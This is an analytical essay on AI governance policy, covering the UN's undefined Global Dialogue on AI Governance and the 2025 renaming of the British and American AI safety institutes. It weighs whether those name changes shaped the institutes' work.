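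When the UN General Assembly created its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, it listed topics for discussion without defining AI governance. This avoided a long argument, but may only have postponed it. Governments will have to decide each year what belongs on the agenda, and they will have no agreed definition to refer to when they disagree.

The 2005 definition of internet governance named the private sector and civil society, which made it harder for governments to claim that the subject was theirs alone. Definitions of AI governance could usefully do the same, since most list norms, laws and institutions without saying who makes them.

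### The renamed AI safety institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The two cases are a good test of whether the words governments use affect the work they do, even though the word removed was "safety" rather than "governance".

The British government changed the name of its AI body three times after first funding it. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

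Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". But the government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would have a new team working with the Home Office on the criminal use of AI. The institute's name and emphasis therefore changed on the same day, so the timing can't show which change led to the other.

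Later evidence suggests that the name didn't limit the institute much. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which most people would call a safety subject. The institute's name might have implied that it would concentrate on criminals and hostile states instead.

Politics is the most plausible explanation for the new name. A few days before Kyle's announcement, US Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. The British government wanted good relations with the new administration, and both governments liked the word "security". The new name may even have made the old work easier to defend.

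The American case is clearer because the political change plainly came first. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would keep making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was also told to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a task that would have seemed odd for a safety institute.

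A new government changed both the American institute's mandate and its name. If Lutnick had kept the old name but issued the same instructions, the staff would presumably have done the same work.

A name could still have effects over time. A researcher who cares about bias may decide not to apply to a "security" institute, and after some years the institute would have fewer people able to study bias, even if a later minister wanted them to. One could check this by comparing the two renamed institutes' job advertisements, budgets and published tests before and after the change with those of Canada's institute, which kept "safety" in its name in 2025. If all three moved towards security at the same pace, the names probably made little difference. With only three institutes and two name changes, though, the comparison could support at most a cautious guess.
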